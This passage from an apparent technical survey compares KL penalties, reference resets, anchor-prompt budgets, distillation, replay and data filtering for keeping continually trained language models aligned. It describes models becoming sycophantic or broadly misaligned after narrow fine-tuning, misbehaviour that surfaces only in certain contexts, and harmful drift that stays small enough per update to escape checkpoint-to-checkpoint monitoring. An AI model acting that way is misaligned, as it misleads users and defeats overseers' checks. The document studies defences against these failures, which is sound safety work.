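0.5 · exp( −20 · d ),

where d is the average of log π − log π_ref over the tokens of an answer, or zero if this is negative. A correct answer with d = 0 earns an extra 0.5, and one with d = 0.05 earns about 0.18. The effect resembles subtracting a KL estimate from the reward, except that the retention reward can never change the total by more than 0.5. By comparison, an ordinary KL penalty in the loss raised accuracy under GRPO only from 73.6% to 74.7%.

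Lou and colleagues then varied the reference model, both in this test and in a five-stage test of finding objects in photographs, which they scored by average precision (higher is better):

| Reference for the retention reward | Naming: accuracy | Naming: forgetting | Finding: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stage's model | 85.92% | 4.69 | 19.31 |
| Running average | 84.86% | 5.65 | 18.61 |
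| Model after the first stage | 83.88% | 7.24 | 17.34 |
| Pretrained model | 82.68% | 9.43 | 16.88 |
| No retention reward | 79.43% | 13.17 | 16.27 |

More recent reference models gave better results, because an older reference pulls the model back towards its state before it had learned most of the objects. The previous model ranked above the running average in both tests, but this difference is uncertain because accuracy varied by about two points between random orders of the objects.

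RaPO measured divergence on new prompts, yet it greatly reduced forgetting. One likely reason is that its tasks were much more alike than those in MRCL. Every prompt in the naming test had the same form and listed all the objects introduced so far.

The labels in these tests were also correct at every stage, so the previous model was always worth preserving. This may not hold when the model is trained on users' ratings. If the last few updates made a chatbot more sycophantic, the previous checkpoint is sycophantic too, and a penalty that keeps the model near that checkpoint preserves the sycophancy.

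#### Ten small steps

Suppose the data stream always rewards a harmful answer by 1 more than the alternative, and the developer resets the reference to the latest checkpoint after each cycle. If training reaches the optimum of the penalised objective, each cycle multiplies the answer's odds by exp(1/β). After n cycles the odds have grown by

exp(1/β)ⁿ = exp( n/β ),

so ten cycles at β = 1 have the same effect as one cycle at β = 0.1. For an answer that starts at 1%, the results are:

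| Cycles at β = 1 | Probability of the answer | KL from the previous checkpoint | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

Each cycle moves the model by at most about 0.12 nats, so a developer who compares each checkpoint only with its predecessor would see nothing unusual. At one cycle every five hours, the whole change takes about two days. If the developer had kept the original model as the reference, the answer would have stayed at 2.7% no matter how many cycles followed.

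The same arithmetic applies to improvements. With resets, the model's probability of giving the new sales tax rate would pass 95% after eight cycles instead of staying at 2.7%. Resets therefore give more influence to rewards that persist, whether or not they are right. An error in a single batch has little effect, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but a steady preference for flattery builds up over successive cycles.

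Resetting less often only slows this process. With a reset after every ten cycles, the answer's odds are multiplied by exp(1/β) once per ten cycles, and its probability reaches 99.6% within about three weeks. A running average also slows the process. If the reference moves a tenth of the way towards the new model after each cycle, measured in log-odds, the answer's probability is 6.3% after ten cycles but passes 95% after 67 cycles, or about two weeks. Lou and colleagues' comparison could not show such slow accumulation of errors, because its rewards were correct.

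Resetting the reference frequently can remove the penalty's effect. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero when the two models are equal, so if each cycle is a single update and the reference is the checkpoint it starts from, the penalty contributes nothing, whatever the value of β. Cursor's data for Tab go stale after one update, so a penalty with this reference would not restrain Tab.

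A developer can combine a fixed and a moving reference by using two penalties, with strength β₀ for the original model and β₁ for the previous checkpoint. Let s be the total gain in the answer's log-odds since the start. For a constant reward advantage of 1, the optimum in each cycle is

sₜ₊₁ = ( 1 + β₁ · sₜ ) / ( β₀ + β₁ ),

and this settles at s = 1/β₀. The fixed reference thus determines how far the model can go in the end, while the moving one slows it down. With β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 0.8, the harmful answer rises to 2.7% in the first cycle, as before. It reaches 47% after ten cycles and never exceeds 60%.

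That limit would also make it harder for the model to learn the new tax rate, so the developer still has to replace the fixed reference from time to time. Doing this after independent experts have checked the new model is safer than doing it on a fixed timetable, because once the new model becomes the reference, the penalty protects everything it has learned, good or bad.

### Budgets on anchor prompts

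Instead of penalising divergence during training, a developer can set a hard limit on it and check it afterwards. The developer keeps a set of anchor prompts, compares the candidate with the reference model on them, and accepts the update only if the divergence is within the limit. Unlike β, this limit does not depend on the scale of the rewards. It also works with any training method, because the check needs only the two models and the prompts.

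Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, built a gate of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B. The model learned new facts through a series of LoRA updates, and questions about the facts from earlier updates served as anchors. Hoy and Celik tried three alternative limits:

| What the gate measures on the anchors | Limit |
|---|---|
| Fall in the share of correct answers | 7% |
| Loss of confidence in the model's own answers | 0.08 bits per token |
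| KL divergence of the updated model from the previous one | 0.7 bits per token |

If an update exceeds the limit, the program looks for the largest fraction of it that passes. If even a small fraction fails, the program rejects the update. In 12 runs of eight updates each, the gate that counted correct answers gave the largest cumulative improvement, but all three gates left the model at a similar KL divergence from its starting point. Models at a similar distance from the reference can therefore differ in how many questions they answer correctly.

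The comparison is limited because the main results use the better of two evaluations for each gate and don't compare the gates with ungated training. The KL budget was also very loose, at about 0.49 nats per token. At that level, Luo and colleagues' bound would allow a complete loss on answers of only five tokens.

Hoy and Celik averaged the divergence over the anchors, so a large change on a few prompts could pass. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, use the worst anchor instead. Their method, CABA, forms mixtures of the old and new weights,

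θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new,

and tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. It accepts the largest α for which KL(π_old‖π) is at most ε on every anchor. Trying every value avoids an assumption in *STABLE*, whose faster search works reliably only if a larger fraction of the update always causes more divergence. Ariq and Shahid prove that this is so for a simple linear output layer, but not for LoRA updates in general.

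The choice between the average and the maximum matters when harm affects few users. In the earlier example, where the model harms only the vulnerable 2% of its users, the divergence in CABA's order is 5.3 for those users but about 0.11 on average. The maximum would reveal the change if even one anchor prompt came from a vulnerable user. But with the maximum, a single corrupted or outdated anchor can also block every useful update. For example, if the sales tax rate changed, an anchor that asks for the rate would block these updates until the developer removed it.

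#### From the anchors to other prompts

The check covers only the anchors themselves. To extend it to other prompts, Ariq and Shahid make two assumptions. Every prompt worth protecting must lie within a distance ρ of some anchor, measured between the model's internal representations, and the divergence must change by at most L per unit of distance. The divergence on any protected prompt is then at most

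ε + L · ρ.

For example, with ε = 0.05, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.25, and most of it comes from the gaps between anchors.

Covering rare prompts by random sampling takes many anchors. Suppose the protected prompts fall into 1,000 small regions, each with 0.1% of the traffic. By Ariq and Shahid's formula, the developer needs about 9,900 random anchors to have a 95% chance of at least one in every region. The developer can cover rare but dangerous requests with fewer anchors by adding them deliberately. The developer should also keep the anchors out of the training data, although repeated decisions to accept or reject updates still leak some information about them.

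Ariq and Shahid tested CABA on movement data from smartphones, with a simple linear classifier that recognised six activities such as walking. The classifier learned from five groups of people in turn:

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training without a gate | 93.04% | 1.01 |
| Replay of old examples | 93.17% | 0.85 |
| CABA, ε = 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| No updates after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 |

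The gate reduced forgetting by about one point but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, so it did more harm than good here. Forgetting was already mild, so the gate had little to prevent. The experiment shows that the procedure works as designed, but it did not measure L or ρ, and it provides little evidence about language models.

#### Budgets that add up

Setting a budget for each update has the same weakness as resetting the reference model after each cycle. In the ten-cycle example, a budget of 0.05 per cycle would leave the first three updates unchanged. If the developer scaled back the later updates just enough to meet the budget, the harmful answer would reach 99.6% after 12 cycles instead of ten. A total budget of 0.05, measured from the original model, would stop the harmful answer at about 8%.

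Ariq and Shahid prove a limit on the total change in performance over several updates, and this limit grows with each update. They therefore advise developers to track both the divergence of each update and the cumulative divergence, and to compare the model periodically with a stable reference. If the anchors included questions about the new tax rate, a limit on cumulative divergence would hold the probability of the model giving that rate at about 8%, as a fixed reference would. The developer therefore has to decide which behaviour should stay fixed and choose the anchors accordingly.

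### Condition-anchored distillation

Anchor prompts can also take part in the training itself. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Language Models Under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*, keep a small set of old prompts, which they call conditions, but not the answers. Before each new stage of training, a frozen copy of the current model writes an answer to every old prompt. The model then learns the new task while a penalty keeps its token probabilities on these answers close to those of the frozen copy:

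loss on the new data + β · KL(π_ref‖π) on the old prompts.

This is a KL penalty in the order that guards against forgetting, and it is computed on the old prompts, as Luo and colleagues' bound requires. It resembles replay, but it trains the model on the reference model's full probabilities instead of a single answer. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Replaying only the more likely answer would train the model to give that answer every time, while the penalty would train it to keep giving both.

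In the main test, a small model with 219 million weights learned four sets of invented facts in turn. It was a masked-diffusion model, which fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Li and colleagues kept 64 prompts from each earlier set and measured the average loss on all four sets at the end:

| Training | Facts in the original order | Facts in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
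| New data only | 2.927 | 2.168 |
| With condition-anchored distillation | 1.114 | 0.891 |

The method closed most of the gap to training on all the facts at once, which gave a loss of 0.805, and it did not make the newest facts harder to learn. In a separate test with two tasks, Li and colleagues used the same generated answers for replay and for distillation. The loss was 0.291 with replay and 0.237 with distillation, so the difference comes from matching the full probabilities.

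The evidence is weaker for ordinary language models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Qwen3 models still answered in the right format after further training. But the effect on correct answers varied between runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse. A lower loss on old prompts therefore does not guarantee that the model still solves the problems.

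The method also assumes that the anchors are close to the other old prompts. Li and colleagues' limit on the average change over all old prompts is the change on the anchors plus a term for this distance, much like L · ρ in CABA. The frozen copy is also the only source of the old behaviour. If it has already forgotten something or become sycophantic, the penalty preserves the fault, and because each stage uses a new copy, such faults can accumulate. Discarding the answers doesn't solve the privacy problem either, because a user's prompt often contains the most personal part of a conversation.

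Some forgetting may be easier to repair than it looks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained models on a series of text-classification tasks, then retrained only the output layer. This closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together for models that had used replay or distillation, and about three quarters of it for models trained on each new task alone. The models had therefore kept most of the information about the old tasks but no longer used it correctly. However, the repair requires labelled examples of the old tasks, and users get wrong answers until the developer carries it out.

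## Filtering and the KL penalty compared

A filter changes the examples that a model learns from, while a KL penalty limits how closely the model follows them. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this difference matters. A developer makes one supervised update with β = 1, so the optimum lies halfway between the training data and the reference model. The filter catches 90% of the harm it recognises and wrongly rejects 5% of everything else. The reference model gives each answer 1% of the time, and the last three columns show how often the updated model gives it.

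| Answer | Share of the stream | Filter only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the filter recognises it | 10% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Harmful, but the filter does not recognise it | 10% | 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| New and needed, such as the new sales tax rate | 90% | 90% | 45.5% | 45.5% |

Without the filter or the penalty, the updated model would give each answer as often as it appears in the stream. In the first row, 10 of every 100 answers in the stream are harmful. The filter keeps 1 of those 10 and 85.5 of the other 90, so harmful answers make up 1/86.5 of the training data, or 1.2%. The penalty alone moves the model halfway back to the reference, which lowers its rate of harmful answers from 10% to 5.5%.

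The filter reduces only the harm that it recognises, so unrecognised harm, in the second row, stays at 10%. The penalty does not depend on recognising harm, but it moves every answer the same fraction of the way back towards the reference model, including the answer that users need. Reducing recognised harm to 1.2% with the penalty alone would require a β of about 57, and the needed answer would then reach only 2.5%. The needed answer can reach 80% only if the developer keeps β below about 0.13, and at that strength the penalty reduces unrecognised harm only from 10% to 9%.

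These figures assume that the three answers belong to different prompts, that training reaches its optimum, and that the filter is equally likely to reject any good answer. If the filter rejected 40% of the answers with the new tax rate, as it might with an unfamiliar topic, the needed answer would reach 85% with the filter alone and 43% with both the filter and the KL penalty. The table also covers only one update, so it doesn't show what happens when a model learns to get around the filter.

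The penalty does less damage if the developer computes it on prompts whose answers should stay the same. Two sets of experiments that seem to contradict each other differ in whether they computed it on such prompts.

### Five defences against broad misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for ways to stop narrow training on bad answers from spoiling a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They had in mind companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 bad answers from one of four fields (insecure code, or harmful legal, medical or security advice), and tried five defences:

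- A KL penalty with β = 0.1, computed on the new training data, with the original model as the reference.
- A penalty on changes in the model's internal activity.
- Preventive steering, which adds a persona vector for evil to the model's activity during training. The weights then have less need to move in that direction to fit the bad answers.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so that the bad answers fit the prompt.
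- Replay of ordinary helpful conversations, which they call interleaving. The added conversations amounted to 5% of the new data.

They chose the replay examples either at random or with a version of Moore and Lewis's loss gap. For each candidate answer they computed the loss under the aligned model and the average loss under several deliberately misaligned ones, and scored the answer by

(misaligned loss − aligned loss) / aligned loss,

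with a small constant in the denominator to keep it from getting too close to zero. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5. High-scoring answers are ones that a misaligned model would be unlikely to write, so training on them should work against misalignment. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed them. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the field under test.

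The table averages the results over the four fields. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on internal activity | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
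| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Replay, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Replay, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues rate selected replay best overall. They count it as a success if the model still learns the narrow bad behaviour, because a customer's fine-tuning should teach what the customer's data contain. But a developer who trains on users' conversations does not want the model to learn bad medical advice from them, even for medical questions. By that standard the KL penalty did better than replay, because it nearly halved the bad answers in the trained field, while replay left them as common as before.

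The ranking also changed with the size of the model. In the same tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the share of misaligned general answers averaged 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with selected replay. Raising the replay examples to 50% of the new data reduced the replay figure to 0.3% but required correspondingly more training compute. Each figure for these two models comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

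#### What the penalty did to useful learning

Kaczér and colleagues also trained the 7B model on harmless tasks to find out how much the defences hindered learning. One task was algebra with the meanings of + and × swapped. Another was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

| Task | Before training | Trained without a defence | With the KL penalty | With selected replay |
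|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| Algebra, + and × swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 36.1% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 40.3% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped symbols. It also failed on two harder versions of the task, where ordinary training reached 34% and 38%. But the penalty did no harm in Faroese, where the model had answered no questions correctly before training. A score of zero before training therefore does not predict whether the penalty will block learning.

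The original model's confidence in a different answer may matter more. Suppose it gives the right symbol in the altered algebra a probability of one in a billion. If the penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), as the notation in the paper suggests, the optimal probability for that symbol at β = 0.1 is about 48%, even if every training example contains it. An answer that needs five such symbols would be right only about 3% of the time. With the reverse order, KL(π_ref‖π), each symbol would reach 91% and the whole answer 62%. In Faroese, the original model probably spreads its probability over many possible words, so the probability of any one of them is easier to raise. This explanation is an inference, and the experiments did not compare the two orders.

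A weaker penalty would have hindered learning less, but it would also have protected less. On medical advice the results were:

| β | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% |

At β = 0.3 the model learned hardly any of the bad medical advice. That would suit a developer whose medical data were all bad, but the same penalty would probably have kept the model from learning much from good medical data too. When the model was trained on insecure code, by contrast, β = 0.03 reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 4.0% to 0.5%, while the model still wrote insecure code almost as often as it did without a penalty.

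The same trade-off was milder in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on school-level maths problems. Without a KL penalty, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. It reached 88% with β = 0.1 and 78% with β = 0.3, but with β = 1 it fell to 61%, below its starting accuracy. Random replay did not reduce accuracy. Preventive steering, which had performed very well in supervised training, lowered accuracy to 38% at the strength they tested.

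### The same good examples in the data or in the penalty

In 2025 another group of researchers found a clear advantage for the KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation to try to prevent broad misalignment. Mixing these examples into the training data did not prevent it unless they were weighted so heavily that the model learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better balance between preventing misalignment and learning the task, and also outperformed more elaborate methods.

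A reader of these results was surprised by the gap and argued that if the good answers come from the reference model itself, a penalty on them amounts to adding more of them. The formula for the supervised penalty supports this argument only for KL(π_ref‖π), and the researchers had used KL(π‖π_ref).

The researchers replied that their good answers had not come from the model. Replay therefore taught it the habits of one dataset, while the penalty used only the dataset's prompts and partial answers and preserved the model's own probabilities. The reader had also asked how such data could make a model less aligned. The researchers answered that the examples came from a collection of paired answers, and that some of the preferred answers were better than the alternatives but still not good. They agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with answers from the reference model.

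Kaczér and colleagues did part of this experiment by having the original model write the replay answers. With Qwen2.5-32B and 5% added data, misalignment was about 5%, the same as with ordinary random replay, but incoherent answers fell from 7.4% to 1.8%. In Li and colleagues' comparison on invented facts, both methods used the same generated answers, and matching the full probabilities still did better. The penalty itself therefore probably has some advantage, but a smaller one than the medical experiment suggests.

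Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, also found that a KL penalty lets a model learn bad behaviour in one field without becoming broadly misaligned. According to Kaczér and colleagues, a little further training without the penalty lets the misalignment spread. A developer who trains online would therefore have to keep the penalty in every later update, or remove the bad examples and the behaviour they taught.

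### Why the experiments disagree

The two groups used similar amounts of protective data, since 5% of 5,400 examples is 270. The main difference is where they measured the divergence. Kaczér and colleagues penalised changes on the training prompts, so the penalty opposed what the model was being trained to learn. The other group penalised changes on separate conversations, which left the model freer to change its medical answers. In the opening table, this second approach corresponds to applying β = 1 to the prompts that should stay the same and β = 0 to the question about sales tax.

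The choice of replay data also matters. Kaczér and colleagues used a broad set of ordinary requests with compliant answers. In a follow-up, the other group found that a more varied safety dataset worked better in replay than the original. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in self-reports, in which the model describes itself, reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 more than ordinary benign data did.

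But *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that no single property of the added data explains the dispute, at least in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Much of the disagreement came from the test, whose standard questions are short. Longer versions gave substantially different rates of misalignment. The paper also identifies a region of the model's internal activity that predicts whether a set of replay data will prevent misalignment. Rewriting benign examples to fall within that region made them considerably more protective at both model sizes.

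A trained model's absolute test score can also mislead. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it mixes faults the model had before training, bad behaviour in the trained field, and real spread to other fields. The paper's benchmark instead measures the change from the original model on eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares it with the change after matched harmless training. The same precaution is useful in online training, where a candidate may inherit a fault from the previous checkpoint.

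#### Replay that hides the problem

The most serious doubt about replay comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who found that a model can seem aligned on general questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, attribute this to a false association. If every example about computer security has a bad answer and every replay example is about something else, the model can learn to misbehave whenever security comes up.

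Their remedy is to show the model the context together with good answers. They copy half of the replay examples and add an opening sentence from a random new training prompt to each copy, leaving the answer unchanged. In one copy, for instance, a user says they feel overwhelmed by security alerts on a laptop, then asks for the Instagram account of a character from the film *Frozen*. The method needs no labels or knowledge of which subject is affected.

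One of their tests resembles a stream with harm that a filter has missed. They mixed 600 bad answers from one field with 5,400 ordinary conversations, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture, and added replay equal to 20% of it. They then asked general questions, both alone and after a sentence about a situation in the affected field:

| Protection | Question alone | After a security sentence | After a legal sentence | After a medical sentence |
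|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7–2.4% | 11.5% | 16.9% | 22.0% |
| Ordinary replay | 1.0–1.5% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 18.3% |
| ContextLift | 1.0–1.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4.1% |

The figures are shares of misaligned answers. Ordinary replay appears to have solved the problem only if the second column is read alone. The added sentences caused the improvement with ContextLift. In tests where all the new data were bad, duplicating the replay examples without a new sentence did not help, while adding sentences from everyday conversations gave about three quarters of the benefit.

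Even so, ContextLift protects only the subjects that the bad examples don't cover. When users asked for security, legal or medical advice, the model still gave bad advice in 83% to 93% of its answers. Fixing that would require removing the bad examples or limiting how much the model learns from them. The method also copies personal sentences from users' conversations into further examples, so private data has to be removed first. Mai and Kaczér tested one model and did not compare their method with a KL penalty. A penalty on general prompts may well miss the same misbehaviour that ordinary replay misses, because neither includes the context in which it appears.

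### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

None of these experiments compares a filter with a KL penalty. Replay adds good examples instead of removing bad ones as a filter does, and the effects can differ even if the proportions change equally. Suppose the training data consists of answers about medicine, 10% of them harmful. Doubling the data with conversations about cooking reduces the harmful share of the total to 5%, but 10% of the medical answers are still harmful, and the model may learn to give harmful medical answers at that rate.

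An older study, *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, gives the most direct evidence on this difference. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained models on mixtures in which half the examples were unsafe, then on safe examples. Larger models forgot the unsafe examples faster than the useful ones. The researchers' method, ForgetFilter, therefore removes from the mixture the examples that a model forgets most during safe training. It lowered toxicity by 75% compared with no protection and outperformed replay of safe examples.

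Zhao and colleagues also alternated unsafe and safe training, which is closer to online training. The models seemed to recover after each safe stage but resumed the unsafe behaviour as soon as unsafe data returned. ForgetFilter gave the best protection in this setting too, but it has two limits that would matter in a chat log. The difference in forgetting that it relies on disappeared when the safe and unsafe examples concerned different kinds of harm, such as bias for the safe examples and toxicity for the unsafe ones, and it did not appear in the smallest model. The largest model they tested had 7 billion weights.

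Filters can also reduce emergent misalignment itself. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) describes a filter that removes the training examples closest to toxic features in the model's internal activity. It reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing examples at random or using a language-model judge to choose them. The KL penalty achieved a reduction of about 92% in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, but the models and datasets were different, so the two figures do not show which remedy works better.

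Other work tests a filter over several rounds, or tests both remedies without comparing them. *No Model Required* (2026) trains a model on its own texts for six rounds, selecting 40 of 80 each round. Selecting texts by a measure of their predictability resulted in 42% more variety in three-word sequences than unfiltered training. A filter based on a language model's probabilities increased variety by only 7%, which could be due to chance.

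*GUI-Libra* (2026), a method for training agents to operate graphical interfaces, both filters the data and penalises KL divergence. Filtering improved results on three benchmarks, in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, performance declined while the training reward kept rising, and a small penalty prevented this. The penalty also made tests on recorded tasks a better guide to success on live ones, which helps a developer who has to decide from a test whether to deploy an update. But the filter and the penalty were tested in separate experiments, so the results don't show what one adds to the other.

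There seems to be no published comparison of filtering and the KL penalty on a live stream of user data. Williams and colleagues came closest, using simulated users, because they added filters to a training method that already kept the model close to a reference model. However, they varied the filter but not the strength of that constraint, so the two effects can't be separated.

A developer could fill this gap by comparing four versions of a model: one with neither remedy, one with the filter, one with the penalty and one with both. Each would serve a random quarter of the users who agree to take part, and would train only on conversations with its own users. The logs would have to be kept separate, because a shared log would let bad answers from an unfiltered version into the other versions' training data. Independent experts would have to judge the outcomes, since users' ratings might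 themselves be unreliable.

### Cost, inspection and delay

The two remedies can take about the same computing time. Kaczér and colleagues call the reference model's extra pass negligible, but it adds about 11% to the computation for training if, as they estimate, training on an example takes nine times as much computation as a forward pass. By the earlier rule of thumb, it adds about a third. A judge as large as the model also needs one pass to read each conversation, including those it rejects, plus the time to write a verdict. A fixed rule or a small classifier needs far less computation.

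Selecting replay data adds little compute if the developer reuses the selection across training runs. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates for a model with 7 billion weights would take 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 80 hours for the 100 training runs that could use the selection.

People's time is the larger expense. Suppose 100,000 conversations arrive in a five-hour cycle, experts check 1% of the filter's decisions, and each check takes two minutes. The checks would take about 33 hours, so seven people would have to work continuously. The KL penalty doesn't need people to make checks during the update, but someone has to choose the anchor prompts and confirm that the reference model's answers to them are still right.

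A filter is easier to inspect than a KL penalty because the developer can read the rejected examples, find out which rule removed them, and restore them if the rule was wrong. When a model trained with a penalty fails to learn the new tax rate, its training record contains the right examples but doesn't show which ones had too little effect. The developer can measure the divergence on each prompt, but this shows how far the model moved, not whether it should have. A log of rejected examples doesn't show what the model learned from the accepted ones, so it is useful to have both the log and the divergence measurements.

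Filtering and the KL penalty also cause different delays. A filter delays the data until there is enough evidence to judge it. If the best sign of good code is that it is still in use a week later, a filter that relies on this sign makes every example at least a week old, and the model may have changed more than 30 times by then. A penalty instead slows the change in the model. With β = 1 and a reference that moves to the latest checkpoint after every cycle, the needed answer in the opening table would reach 45.5%, 68%, 79% and 84% in the first four cycles. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 45.5%.

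Finally, a penalty preserves any fault in its reference model, which Kaczér and colleagues assume is aligned. If the reference model already gave the recognised harmful answer 30% of the time, the filter alone would still reduce that rate to 1.2%, but adding the penalty with β = 1 would raise it to 15.6%.

A filter can be contaminated in the same way if its judge is trained on the stream. The risk is greatest when the same model serves as both judge and reference. If that model were sycophantic, the filter would let flattering answers into the data, and the KL penalty would discourage the updates needed to make the trained model less flattering.

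### A combined cycle

Because the remedies fail in different cases, it makes sense to use both and to test the model before deployment. The developer first sets aside a random sample of the new conversations for testing, records which version of the model wrote each answer, and then filters the remaining conversations. Where the model's own behaviour can cause the filter to reject an example, as with Composer's broken tool calls, the developer keeps the example and penalises it in the reward.

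The update then combines the filtered data with a KL penalty and replay examples to protect existing behaviour. On the anchor prompts, the penalty uses a checked reference model to preserve the behaviour that should stay fixed. The replay examples teach good behaviour in the contexts of the new data, as ContextLift does. On the new prompts, the penalty should be weak enough for the model to learn the needed answers, so protection there depends more on the filter and the reward.

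Next the developer compares the candidate with both the deployed model and the fixed reference. For each part of the product, some anchor prompts should include a sentence from that part. In Mai and Kaczér's medical mixture with ordinary replay, 1.5% of answers were misaligned without such a sentence and 18.3% with one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, a tester would need 199 answers without the sentence but only 15 with it. The developer should also read the answers with the largest divergence and check separately that the model has learned the new facts.

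If the candidate passes, the developer releases it to a small group of users first, while a random comparison group keeps the older version. If it fails, or the first users have problems with it, the developer restores the last good checkpoint. Further training on good data is less reliable, since Dubiński and colleagues still found hidden misbehaviour after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation.

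When restoring the old weights, the developer should also set aside everything logged since the fault first appeared, because the log still contains the faulty model's answers. The developer should also restore the filter, the reference model and the replay examples if they changed after that date.

#### When to refresh the filter and the reference

A filter needs an update when the facts or policies it relies on change, or when experts disagree with its decisions more often. The experts should check both accepted and rejected examples, topic by topic. If they find no harmful examples in a random sample of 300 accepted ones, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted examples are harmful in ways the experts can recognise. Each topic of special concern needs a separate sample.

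The reference model should change less often than the filter, and only after the new model has passed independent checks. If only a few facts are out of date, it is safer to remove prompts about them from the anchors and keep the reference. The developer should also not replace the filter and the reference in the same cycle, because if the next candidate is worse, it would be hard to tell which replacement was the cause.

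#### Matching symptoms to settings

The measurements from such a cycle often point to the setting that needs attention:

| Observation | Likely fault | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find a familiar kind of harm in the accepted data | The filter is too lenient | Tighten the filter and add labelled examples of that harm |
| Rejected data contain many good examples on one topic | The filter is outdated or too strict | Correct the filter and restore those examples |
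| The new answer is common in the filtered data but rare in the model's output | The penalty is too strong, or an anchor is outdated | Lower β on those prompts or remove the anchor |
| Older abilities decline although the new data are sound | The penalty and replay don't cover those abilities | Add anchor prompts and replay examples from the older tasks |
| General tests look good, but answers in one part of the product are bad | Bad data from that part, and no good examples in the same context | Filter that part again and add replay in its context |
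| Every update passes, but the total divergence keeps growing | The reference moves too often | Compare with an older, checked model |
| The model stays close to the reference and still misbehaves | The reference has the same fault | Go back to an earlier reference |
| Ratings rise while experts' judgements fall | The reward favours the wrong answers | Change the reward, and pause updates until it is corrected |
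| The new task improves early, and other behaviour worsens later in the same run | Training goes on too long | Stop earlier or take smaller steps |

The last row draws on *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), in which models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. Elcock and colleagues' results gave less support for stopping early. A shorter run is still one of the easiest changes to try, because it needs no new labels or second model.

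Several rows can apply at once, so the developer should confirm the diagnosis by retraining from the checkpoint before the update with one setting changed. If the new tax rate is missing from the model's answers, for instance, the developer could restore the rejected examples in one run and lower β in another. In the opening table, removing the penalty would raise the needed answer from 45.5% to 90%, while removing the filter would leave it at 45.5%, so the penalty would be the cause.
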